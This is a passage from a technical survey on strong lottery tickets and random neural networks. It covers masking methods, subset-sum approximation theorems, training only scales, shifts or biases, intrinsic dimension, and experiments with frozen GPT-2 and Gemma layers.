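The other method is designed for networks whose layers may need to keep different shares of their weights. Even a network with three weight matrices and 950 weights has over 18 million combinations of shares to try. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) adds a dummy score for every real one and keeps the top half of the combined list. Dummies in the top half take places that real weights would otherwise fill, but add nothing to the network.

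For example, suppose four weights have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the dummies have 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The top four scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so the layer keeps two real weights. If training raises the third weight's score to 0.8, that weight replaces a dummy in the top four, and the layer keeps three. The dummies receive no gradient, and fixing them at their random starting values gave nearly the same accuracy. Because real weights and dummies are ranked together, the number of real weights kept can differ between layers.

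Christopherson and colleagues tested this mainly on Fashion-MNIST, with three hidden layers of 256 units and 5,000 training examples. With both methods set to remove 90% of the weights, double scoring reached 82.7% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%, but double scoring had removed only 81.3% of the weights. When it did remove 90%, its accuracy was 78.0%, practically the same as edge-popup's. Its advantage in this test is therefore that it needs less tuning. The network has only about 330,000 weights, so the test is weak evidence about large models.

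The same experiment shows how much a mask for a strong lottery ticket differs from one for an ordinary ticket. With 90% of the weights removed and the rest left at their random values, networks masked by SNIP and GraSP had about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while those masked by iterative magnitude pruning reached 64.2%.

### Random transformers that translate

Language is a harder test. Researchers have applied masks to random transformers since at least 2021, when Shen, Yao and colleagues used edge-popup for translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

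They also reused a single random layer throughout the transformer, with a different mask each time. This used 30% less memory than drawing new random weights for every layer and did about as well. Given the similar performance, the particular random values can't have mattered much.

In the table, every masked model keeps half of its random weights. The German-to-English task had about 129,000 training sentences, and the English-to-German task had 4.5 million.

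| Model | German to English (BLEU) | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, everything random | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Mask, pretrained token tables | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| Same, twice as deep | 31.51 | 21.76 |
| Same, twice as wide | 34.14 | 25.24 |
| Full training, standard size | 34.66 | 27.51 |

With all weights random, including the token tables, the masked transformer reached 85% of the trained model's score on the small task but only 63% on the large one. One would expect this if full training makes better use of additional data, though the two tasks differ in more than size.

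Doubling the width nearly closed the gap on the small task. That model's kept weights and token tables totaled 18 million numbers, compared with 39 million in the trained transformer. But the token tables came from transformers already trained to translate, and for the wide model on the small task, Shen and colleagues trained a full network themselves and took its tables. The score of 34.14 therefore comes from a network whose random weights were masked but whose token tables had been fully trained on the task.

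They also tried two tests of language understanding, using masked versions of RoBERTa (a transformer for analyzing text) with pretrained token tables. In one test, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in the other, whether one sentence follows from another. The larger masked model reached 84% and 92% of the trained standard model's accuracy. These ratios make the results look better than they are, because guessing alone would achieve a good part of the trained model's accuracy.

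Tsayag and Lindenbaum extended masks to image transformers. On CIFAR-10, a random Swin-T (a transformer that processes an image in small windows) scored 80% with half its weights removed, compared with 87.3% after full training. They present these subnetworks as the first strong lottery tickets in transformers, overlooking the translation results.

### Random language models

In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) applied edge-popup to language modeling rather than translation. They used GPT-2 networks of three sizes with random weights and the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. The largest network, GPT-2 medium, has roughly 350 million weights, which is small by current standards but much larger than the image networks above.

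Otsuka and colleagues found that the usual random weights were too small in the transformer's attention. There, each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. Standard attention divides each match by the square root of the lists' length, and that square root is 8 in these models. They multiplied the random weights that produce both lists by about 2.8, which makes each match about 8 times larger (2.8 × 2.8) and cancels the division.

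The change lowered the loss at all three sizes, and both smaller and larger factors did worse. One likely reason is that small random weights make all the matches nearly equal, so each token receives a nearly uniform average of the others. A mask can't fix this because it can't enlarge a weight.

Otsuka and colleagues say the losses of their rescaled masked models approach those of trained models. This is encouraging because a random transformer with only its token tables trained did much worse than a fully trained one on simple stories. But low loss on one collection of text doesn't establish that a model has the range of abilities people expect of a language model. Otsuka and colleagues also prove that large enough random attention layers contain good subnetworks, but their proof doesn't show that edge-popup will find them.

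Researchers have also learned masks for larger language models, but often starting from pretrained weights rather than random ones. *PATCH* (2025) uses 2 billion tokens to learn masks for models such as Llama-3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. Those weights are pretrained on trillions of tokens, so learning a mask only requires finding which parts of a capable model can be removed.

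## How large must a random network be to contain a good subnetwork?

Edge-popup found good masks in the random networks people tried it on, but experiments can't show that every large random network has one. Several theorems show that, for any given smaller network (the target), a large enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork with nearly the same outputs. If the target is a well-trained image classifier, the subnetwork is a good classifier too, even though no weight values have changed.

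Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof. Take a target F with ℓ layers of at most d ReLU units, and a random network with 2ℓ layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If the random network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, some mask turns it into a network G with

|F(x) − G(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1

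Here ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of an unlucky draw. The inputs must be limited because these networks have no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output and the error. The theorem also assumes that no layer of the target lengthens a vector and no weight exceeds 1/√n in a unit with n inputs.

In this first version, "wide enough" means a width of order d⁵ℓ²/ε², ignoring logarithms. For a target with ten layers of 100 units and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 10¹⁵ hidden units for every weight in the target. The width is so large because the construction uses only random weights that are individually close to the right value. A uniform random weight has a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of a given value, and each path through a hidden unit has two weights that must both be close enough.

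### Adding up random numbers

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, found that imitating a weight takes far fewer random numbers if several of them can be added together. Suppose the target weight is 0.62 and the random numbers are 0.91, −0.35, 0.27, −0.58, 0.44 and 0.13. The closest single number is 0.44, which is off by 0.18. But a mask that keeps 0.91, −0.58 and 0.27 gives a sum of 0.60, which is off by only 0.02.

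Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count, so twenty numbers have over a million. Near zero, the sums of those subsets are typically a few millionths apart. George Lueker proved in 1998 that a set of uniform random numbers is very likely to have a subset whose sum is within ε of any target between −1 and 1 if the set's size is about a constant times log(1/ε). Finding a single random number that close to the target takes about 1/ε draws.

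*A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) gives a simple argument for the logarithm. A value is covered if some subset of the numbers drawn so far sums to within ε of it. A new number X also covers every value z for which z − X was already covered, because X can be added to the subset that reached z − X. On average, each new number raises the covered share p by at least p(1 − p)/4. So the covered share grows by at least 12.5% per number until it reaches half, and then the uncovered share shrinks by at least 12.5% per number. Halving ε halves the share covered at the start, but about six more numbers make up for that even at the slowest rate.

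### From one weight to a whole network

In a real network, the random numbers are the weights into and out of ReLU units. For an input x, a hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v contributes v·max(0, u·x), which equals v·u·x when u and x have the same sign and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore responds to only one sign of x, so imitating one target weight takes both units with positive u and units with negative u.

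For example, a unit with u = 0.7 and v = 0.9 turns an input of 1 into 0.63, and a unit with u = −0.8 and v = −0.78 turns an input of −1 into −0.624. Together they behave roughly like a single weight of 0.62. For every target weight, Malach and colleagues use one unit of each kind, while Pensia and colleagues use a group of each kind. The products v·u within a group take the place of the six numbers in the earlier example. They aren't uniformly distributed, but Lueker's result extends to them.

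For a layer with d inputs and d outputs, the mask leaves each hidden unit connected to only one input, so that every input has its own group of units. Each unit still has a separate random weight to each of the d outputs. The mask can therefore make one group approximate d different target weights by keeping a different selection of outgoing weights for each output. The hidden layer needs only d groups, although the target layer has d² weights. The random network is twice as deep as the target because two random layers replace each target layer.

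Small errors in the weights add up across units and layers. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, show that if no layer lengthens a vector and no unit's output exceeds 1, it is enough to get every weight right to within

ε/(e·ℓ·d^(3/2)), where e ≈ 2.718

For the target with ten layers of 100 units, the required accuracy is about 4 parts in 10 million. Finding a single random number that close to each target weight would be impractical, but finding a subset with a sum that close takes a pool of only a few dozen random numbers, depending on the constant.

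If we drop the assumption about how much layers lengthen vectors and allow as much lengthening as their weights permit, the required accuracy in this example becomes 10²⁰ times finer. But the bound that Orseau and colleagues prove depends only logarithmically on the accuracy, so the number of hidden units per target weight rises only from 630 to 2,450.

Their proof appeared at about the same time as Pensia's and works differently. They draw the random weights from a distribution with many small values, where as many weights fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. This lets them build a target weight almost like a binary number, taking a large random piece first, then smaller and smaller ones, and skipping any that would overshoot. They suspected that ordinary uniform weights would work too, and Pensia and colleagues proved it.

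The table compares the required widths, omitting constants and, in the first row, a logarithm. The last column uses the same example, and C is the theorem's unspecified constant.

| Theorem | Random weights | Width of the added hidden layers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | uniform | d⁵ℓ²/ε² | about 10¹⁹ |
| Orseau and colleagues | mostly small | d² log(dℓ/ε) | about 6.3 million |
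| Pensia and colleagues | uniform, normal and others | d log(dℓ/ε) | about 1,600 × C |

Both 2020 improvements are called logarithmic, but they differ by a factor of d. For each target weight, Orseau and colleagues need a logarithmic number of hidden units, each with 200 weights in the example, while Pensia and colleagues need a logarithmic number of random weights.

The logarithmic constructions need a smaller random network, but their subnetwork is less sparse. Malach's subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor, but it sits inside an extremely large network. The logarithmic constructions use many random weights for each target weight, so their subnetwork is considerably larger than the target.

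### Why the logarithm can't go away

Pensia and colleagues also prove a lower bound by counting. A network with m weights has 2^m masks, so it has at most 2^m subnetworks. A target layer with d² weights, each of which can take roughly 1/ε distinguishable values, has about (1/ε)^(d²) distinguishable versions. To have a subnetwork near each of them, the random network needs

m ≥ d² log₂(1/ε)

weights, up to a constant. This holds for any distribution of random weights. A mask entry supplies one bit, and a target weight accurate to one part in a thousand takes about ten. Pensia's bound on width therefore can't be improved much for networks of a fixed depth, though it is unknown whether very deep random networks could do better.

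Chijiwa and colleagues conclude that pruning fixed weights can express less than training can with the same amount of memory. Their method of redrawing unused weights gets around the bound. They prove that, with enough redraws, hidden layers only twice as wide as the target's are sufficient. For the example above, the proof requires about 33 million redraws, far more than they used in their experiments. The theorem explains why redrawing helps, but it doesn't predict how much it helps in a run of normal length.

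With weights of limited precision, the subnetwork can match the target exactly. Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, treat weights as multiples of a smallest step. The subset-sum problem then involves whole numbers and has a sharp threshold. With n random numbers of size up to M, there are exponentially many exact solutions if n is comfortably above log₂ M, and almost certainly none if n is well below it. Kumar and Natale prove that the required width is of order d times the number of bits per weight, and that this is optimal for two-layer networks. The theorem also assumes that the layers' outputs are rounded. Its failure probability shrinks only slowly as the number of bits grows, but Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale later proved a version in which it shrinks exponentially.

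Edge-popup did much better with signed constants than with normally distributed weights, the opposite of what one would expect if these proofs explained its success. Subset sums of signed constants are all multiples of a single constant, so adding more numbers doesn't fill the wide gaps between them. There are theorems for weights with only two values, but the best one that Kumar and Natale describe, from 2022, requires a random network that is deeper by a logarithmic factor and wider by the square of a logarithmic factor.

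The theorems also require more than a practical task does. To classify photographs, a subnetwork only has to get most labels right, and a huge number of functions would do that. The theorems require it to closely match one particular network on every allowed input, including inputs that look nothing like photographs. This difference is probably why a random Wide ResNet-50 could match a trained ResNet-34 with only about three times as many weights, far fewer than the proofs require.

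### Convolutions and attention

In 2022, da Cunha, Natale and Viennot extended the theorem to convolutional networks, but only for positive inputs. Burkholz (2022), in *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets*, removed that restriction and also covered networks with shortcuts between layers.

Attention needed a new argument because it multiplies two transformed versions of the input together. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the match between tokens x and y is

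xᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ y / √n

where n is the length of the query and key lists. A mask on one random matrix can't imitate an arbitrary target matrix, since it can only keep a weight or remove it. Otsuka and colleagues noticed that it doesn't have to, because the match depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Two random matrices multiplied together already form a two-layer block, so the subset-sum argument applies to their product and the random attention needs no additional layers. The same is true of the two matrices that carry information from one token to another.

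For inputs with d numbers per token and H attention heads, the query and key lists in each random head must have a length of at least

C·d·log(8Hα³d^(3/2)/ε)

where α limits the size of the inputs. The proof draws the random query and key weights from a range that is wider by a factor of n^(1/4). With n = 64, this is the factor of 2.8 that improved the masked GPT-2 models in the previous section.

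The proof led to a better method, but the theorem doesn't cover those models. It requires each head to be wider than its input by a logarithmic factor, while in the small GPT-2 the heads are 64 wide and the inputs have 768 numbers. The version for whole transformers also leaves out normalization layers, which GPT-2 has. In that version, the logarithm contains exponents that grow with the square of the number of blocks, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the required width.

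Otsuka and colleagues tested the theorem on a toy task, estimating the speed of points moving around a circle. They trained a small attention layer on the task, then built masks for 100 random layers by solving the subset-sum problems directly. The error was close to 0.8·exp(−0.06n), where n is the width, so it fell tenfold each time the width grew by about 38. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes a width of about 73, for inputs of only two numbers. As the proof predicts, the error stayed bounded as sequences got longer. With several transformer blocks, the error was larger but fell at the same rate as width increased.

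### A copy of every network, good or bad

In the experiment with transformer blocks, the random networks imitated the targets even though the targets were untrained, because the theorem holds whatever the target computes. Pensia and colleagues prove that a single random network very probably contains near-copies of all targets of the given size simultaneously. One of these targets may recognize dogs, another labels every dog a cat, and far more compute nothing useful.

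The theorem therefore can't explain why a small network that recognizes dogs exists. It assumes that network exists and shows that a larger random network contains a subnetwork that approximates it. All the information about dogs comes from the target network, and the mask copies it into the random one. Like the universal approximation theorem, this theorem only shows that certain networks exist. Malach and colleagues point out that the two theorems together imply that pruned random networks are also universal approximators.

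Pensia and colleagues carried out the construction on MNIST. They first trained a network with 397,000 weights to 97.19% accuracy. For each weight, they then drew about 21 random numbers from a range adjusted to suit the trained network, and used a commercial solver to find the best subset. The resulting network had the same accuracy. Building it took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, or about seven core-seconds per weight. It used 3.7 million random numbers, or roughly nine per weight, so this figure presumably counts only the numbers the solver kept.

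This is a convincing check on the theory, but it is pointless as a way to obtain a classifier because it starts by fully training one.

### Finding the mask without a target

In practice, the main obstacle to finding a good subnetwork is that nobody has the target. There are only training examples, and the search has to find a mask that fits them. If the target were known, the subset-sum problems would be manageable. Subset sum is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly, but the cases here are small. With 21 numbers there are only about two million subsets, few enough to check one by one, and the piece-by-piece method of Orseau and colleagues is faster still.

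Malach and colleagues show that this search is hard in the worst case. They first prove that a wide enough three-layer random network contains a near-copy of any two-layer network of a given size. An algorithm that always found the best mask for such a network would therefore produce a network at least about as good as the best two-layer network of that size. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can do that for every data set, so no fast algorithm can always find the best mask.

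The same result applies to ordinary training, which is hard in the worst case but still works well on photographs and text. The argument shows that choosing a mask isn't fundamentally easier than training, since a fast and reliable method for it would also solve the hard cases of training, but it doesn't show that choosing a mask is harder. Orseau and colleagues write that "Pruning is as hard as learning", and give the example of a network whose weights can take only two values, where choosing a mask is practically the same task as choosing the weights.

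Malach and colleagues hoped that pruning might at least allow very different search methods that could succeed where gradient descent fails. So far, the practical methods, including edge-popup and Tsayag and Lindenbaum's gates, still use gradients.

The subnetworks such a method finds can also be worse than the best ones that exist. In a second experiment on MNIST, Pensia and colleagues ran edge-popup on random networks arranged as in their proof and on plain wide ones with about the same number of weights. According to the theory, both should contain similarly good subnetworks, but the accuracies differed noticeably. In the networks arranged as in the proof, removing the extra ReLU units helped when few weights were left.

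### Removing whole units

Pruning entire units is easier to exploit in hardware than pruning single weights, because it leaves smaller weight matrices. Malach and colleagues prove that for networks with one hidden layer, pruning units is much weaker than pruning single weights, and is equivalent to training a readout on random features.

One direction of the proof is that training the readout on a random network's features can do at least as well as removing some of its units. Removing a unit is equivalent to setting its readout weight to zero while the other readout weights keep their random starting values, and a trained readout could use those same weights.

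Conversely, suppose a trained readout on k random units has a small error. A large enough random network contains many separate groups of k units. In each group, a unit is kept only if its random readout weight is close to the weight that training would give it. With weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, about one unit in ten is kept. Each group alone approximates the trained readout poorly because most of its units are missing, but different groups are missing different units, so the sum over many groups is close to the trained readout, apart from an overall scale. The number of units required is polynomial in k and in the accuracy.

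Unit pruning therefore has all the limits of random features, which Yehudai and Shamir proved can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. Weight pruning can approximate that neuron using a random network of polynomial size, as long as the inputs are bounded. Masking individual weights can turn a unit toward a useful direction, which removing whole units can't do for the units that remain.

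In exchange, a good set of units is easy to find. The proof gives a polynomial-time algorithm that fits a readout to each group, then discards the units whose random weights are far from the fitted ones. Malach and colleagues call this algorithm very naive, and it doesn't keep the readouts it trains. They also prove that, under a standard condition on the data, unit pruning can fit any finite set of training examples with a width that depends on the number of examples but not on the number of inputs.

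Deeper networks may be less restricted. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) proves that random convolutional networks contain good subnetworks even when pruning has to remove weights in regular blocks. The random network must then be larger by a polynomial factor, whereas a logarithmic factor is enough when pruning can remove individual weights.

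## How much can a few trained parameters inside a random network do?

We can keep every unit in a random network, rather than removing some, and train two numbers for each, a scale and a shift, while its incoming weights stay random. Both numbers act before the ReLU, so they affect which inputs turn the unit on. In a deep network, they also change what every later layer receives.

### What a scale and a shift can change

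A unit with scale γ and shift β computes

max(0, γ·(w·x) + β)

In the nine-weight network of the first section, the first hidden unit has the weights (1, −1). For the input (1, 2), its sum is −1 and its output is 0, so changing its readout weight has no effect. Adding a shift of 1.75 raises the sum to 0.75. The unit's readout weight is 1, so the network's output rises from 1.25 to 2, the right answer. Multiplying the original sum by a scale of −0.75 would also work, but the unit's output would then be positive when the second input is larger than the first, rather than when the first is larger.

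A positive scale does less than a shift. With no shift, doubling a ReLU unit's input sum doubles its output, and doubling its readout weight would have the same effect. But if there is a second hidden layer, its units add up the first layer's outputs using fixed random weights, so rescaling individual first-layer units changes the directions they respond to. All the second-layer units receive the same rescaled values, so if both layers have d units, there are only d scales to adjust d² connections.

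Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* that extra width can make up for this. If the inputs are bounded and the shifts are large enough to keep every unit in a wide middle layer switched on, the ReLUs have no effect. Each unit then contributes its column of outgoing weights times its row of incoming weights, multiplied by its scale. A target layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights to match, and d² middle units provide d² scales to choose. For random weights, the equations almost certainly have a solution. The next layer's shifts cancel the constants introduced by the large shifts.

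The copy is exact, whereas the strong lottery tickets in the previous section usually only approximate their target. Copying a layer of 100 units takes 10,000 middle units with two million random weights. It also takes 10,000 scales, as many as the target has weights, so it doesn't save any trained parameters. As with the theorems on strong lottery tickets, calculating the scales requires knowing the target.

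### Training only the normalization

Many image networks already contain these scales and shifts as part of batch normalization. For each filter, this step subtracts the average of the filter's sums over the current batch of images, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a trained scale and shift. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) trained only those two numbers per filter in ResNets and left everything else random, including the readout.

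A ResNet with 110 layers reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, with 8,300 trained parameters out of 1.7 million. Full training reached 93.3%. With partial training, accuracy rose from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. On ImageNet, Frankle and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Networks with 50 layers reached 17% and those with 200 layers reached 32%, while random guessing would score 0.5%.

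As a control, they trained two randomly chosen weights per filter instead of the scale and shift. This reached only 56% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they had to train 8 to 16 such weights per filter to match training the scale and shift. The scale and shift each control a filter's whole output, while changing a single weight alters the filter only slightly.

Training only the readout of the 200-layer network gave 2.7% on ImageNet, although the readout has about two million weights. Training it together with the normalization gave up to 57%. The readout is also the part that a network can most easily do without training, at least for images. When Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix Your Classifier*, kept the readout's weights fixed and trained the inner layers, a ResNet-50 scored 75.3% on ImageNet, the same as with a trained readout. (They still trained one overall scale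 and a shift per category.)

Depth helped more than width. A 434-layer ResNet was 7 points more accurate than a 14-layer one with 32 times the usual width, though both had about 33,000 to 36,000 normalization parameters. In VGG networks, which have no shortcuts, going from 11 to 19 layers raised accuracy from 57% to 61% when only normalization was trained, but lowered it from 41% to 27% when only the readout was trained. One would expect this if scales and shifts work by reshaping later layers, since a readout can't repair a signal that many random layers have scrambled.

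Normalization-only training effectively prunes some filters and adjusts the rest. Between a quarter and a third of the scales ended up within 0.01 of zero, and setting these to exactly zero didn't reduce accuracy. With full training, only about 5% were that small in most networks. In the 110-layer network, a quarter of the scales became negative, which flips the sign of the filter's normalized output.

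These results are impressive for so few trained parameters, but Frankle and colleagues found small, fully trained ResNets with about that many parameters in total that were up to 5 to 10 points more accurate. The method also doesn't save much computation during training, because the error still has to be propagated back through the whole network.

### Training only the shifts

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the universal approximation theorem for one hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights, where only the shifts, usually called biases, are trained. A wide enough layer can approximate the target function with probability as close to one as desired.

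The proof uses biases mainly to turn units off. Some ordinary network approximates the function, and a huge random layer is likely to contain a near-copy of each of that network's units. Every other unit in the layer gets a bias so negative that it stays off for all allowed inputs. But near-copies are rare. With ten inputs, weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, a random unit matches a given unit on all ten incoming weights and the one outgoing weight only about once in 100 billion draws. Williams and colleagues say that the proof overestimates the required width by orders of magnitude, and they treat it only as showing that suitable biases exist.

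Their experiments needed far fewer units. With 32,000 hidden units, training only the biases performed nearly as well as fully training the same network on most of seven image classification tasks, and clearly worse on one, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Full training adjusted about 25 million weights, compared with 32,000 biases. When the number of trained parameters was equal, training only the biases did better on Fashion-MNIST than full training in very small networks and slightly worse in large ones.

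They also compared biases with masks that remove whole units, using the same 10,000 random units for both. On MNIST, the biases reached 93.4% accuracy and the masks 91.9%. The masks kept about 4,500 units, while about 6,200 units in the bias-trained network varied noticeably between images. A bias can do everything a unit mask can and also move the point at which a unit turns on, so a small advantage is unsurprising. The advantage could also come from differences in how they trained the two.

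Biases can't make up for random weights that are too weak, though. In a recurrent network that had to produce a regular oscillation, bias training failed when the random connections were slightly smaller than a critical size. The output followed the first peak and then went flat. Fully trained networks with the same number of trained parameters worked whatever the initial size of their weights. A bias changes how strongly a unit responds to its input, but it can't enlarge the connections between units as a trained scale could.

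Bias training can also be slow. On a simulated reaching task, it took about 10,000 passes through the targets, while a fully trained network with the same number of trained parameters took about 1,000.

### Moving through a random slice of weight space

Scales and shifts are a deliberate choice of what to train. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, let chance decide instead. They write a network's D weights as

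θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ contains the random starting weights, z is a list of d trained numbers, and P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns. Every weight can change, but only in combinations that P allows. The network can therefore move only within a random d-dimensional slice of the space of all possible weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and solves its task whenever a + b = 1. If the weights start at (0.3, 0.1) and can move only along the direction (0.6, 0.8), they reach a solution after a distance of about 0.43, so that distance is the only number that has to be trained. If the task required exactly a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, a random line would almost certainly miss that point. The number of trained parameters needed depends on how many independent requirements the task places on the weights, which can be far fewer than the number of weights.

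Li and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a solution can be found. Requiring an exact solution is too strict for real networks, so they looked for the smallest d that gave at least 90% of full training's performance.

| Task and network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
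| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet, convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The CIFAR-10 figures correspond to only a little over 50% accuracy, because these networks weren't very good even when fully trained. A 20-layer ResNet needed 1,000 to 2,000 trained numbers to reach 90% of the convolutional network's full performance, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, much higher full performance. On ImageNet, training in a slice of 500,000 dimensions gave 34.3% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for full training, even though 500,000 is 40% of the number of weights in the network. Small intrinsic dimensions are therefore partly a result of easy tasks and low targets.

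On MNIST, the intrinsic dimension hardly depended on network size. Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Small fully connected networks trained in full usually needed more trained parameters to reach the same accuracy than a larger network trained only within a random subspace. For convolutional networks this advantage was smaller, and sometimes absent.

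Memorizing takes many more trained parameters than learning a rule. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of 50,000 MNIST images, so that the network could only memorize them, the intrinsic dimension rose to 190,000, or 3.8 trained parameters per label. The random slice can't be small in this case because no rule covers many examples at once.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension precisely as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional slice meets the set of solutions with probability one. For a flat set of solutions, this is the number of independent requirements, as in the example above. But if the solutions all lie within a bounded region, the definition gives the total number of weights, because a smaller slice always has some chance of missing the region. Practical measurements therefore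 need some tolerance, which the 90% threshold provides.

A slice that contains a solution can still be slow to search. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a case where networks trained to satisfy a physical equation reached the same loss with ten trained numbers as with full training, but took longer. Each step also takes more computation than in full training, since the computer has to turn the trained numbers into a complete set of weights before it can run the network.

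### The dispute over frozen GPT-2

A much-discussed 2021 experiment seemed to show that a transformer's inner layers often don't need training. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues froze the attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2, which had been pretrained on text, and trained the remaining parts on tasks such as classifying images and evaluating nested operations on lists of digits (ListOps). The trained parts were the input layer, the output layer, the position table (which marks where each token stands) and the scales and shifts of layer normalization, which rescales the values within each token. For CIFAR-10, they made up less than 0.1% of the parameters.

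Lu and colleagues concluded that this frozen model performed about as well as a transformer trained from scratch. They also ran the experiment with random weights instead of pretrained ones, adding the trained parts one at a time. The task in the first column is to compute the exclusive-or of two bit strings.

| Trained parts of the random transformer | Exclusive-or | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
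|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 50% | 17% | 25% | 20% |
| Also normalization | 100% | 35% | 83% | 46% |
| Also input layer | 100% | 36% | 92% | 56% |
| Also positions | 100% | 37% | 92% | 62% |

Normalization made the largest difference, as the ResNet results would suggest. Adding the input layer first, without normalization, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 24%, and adding the position table first raised it only to 21%. However, Lu and colleagues report 55% in a separate test that trained the input and output layers with normalization frozen. That is hard to reconcile with the 24%, so the exact contribution of normalization is uncertain.

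The random network also had to be deep enough to mix information between tokens. On ListOps, with only the output layer and normalization trained, two random layers did no better than one. Both had 16% to 17% accuracy, while six random layers reached 35% and two pretrained layers reached 36%. Enlarging the random model from 12 layers to 36, with 6.6 times as many parameters, raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 61.7% to 65.7%.

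The claim that the frozen model matches full training depended on the learning rate. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for nearly all tasks. When they trained every weight of the 12-layer pretrained model at that rate, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.9%, compared with 68.2% for the frozen version. They found large transformers hard to train fully on such small data sets, so some of their comparisons used fully trained models with only three layers. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison was between one of these and a frozen model with 36 layers.

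Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks using the same 12-layer network for all of them. For each version, they tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best one on separate validation data, and averaged three runs. The last column gives results for a harder version of CIFAR-10, in which the model receives a grayscale image one pixel at a time.

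| Inner layers | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Pretrained, frozen | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Random, fully trained | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Pretrained, fully trained | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Full training did best on every task, beating the frozen random model by 16 to 19 points on all but MNIST. The results at a learning rate of 0.001 were misleading because that rate suited the frozen models but was close to the point where full training breaks down. On pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10, any lower rate in the search would have reversed the ranking. On ListOps, each rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 0.001 produced a different ranking of the four versions.

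They also found two faults in the original ListOps data. The program cut every sequence to 512 tokens, though some had up to 2,000, and it dropped the closing brackets. No model could have solved the long examples reliably, so the original ListOps scores are weak evidence about any of the methods.

Tuning also improved the random model's accuracy, from about 92% to 98.0% on MNIST and from 36% to 44.2% on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the tuned model is only 0.7 points below a model fully trained from scratch, but it makes about one and a half times as many errors.

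Pretraining improved the frozen model on all four tasks, so the original paper was right that it helps. GPT-2 evidently learned something from text that is useful for other kinds of sequence and that random layers lack.

### Random layers against layers from Gemma

Bektursun's *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) makes the same comparison with a much stronger pretrained model. It freezes six of the 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, and trains an interface around them to process strings of bits. The control is a frozen random transformer with six layers of the same width.

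The tasks were copying a string, adding binary numbers and predicting Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each cell becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbors. The table gives the share of wrong bits at length 30, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows results for a small transformer with about six million parameters, all trained from scratch.

| Task | Frozen random layers (two runs) | Frozen Gemma layers | Small trained transformer |
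|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.181 | 0.068 |
| Addition | 0.380 and 0.379 | 0.209 | not reported |
| Rule 90 | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.252 | 0.164 |

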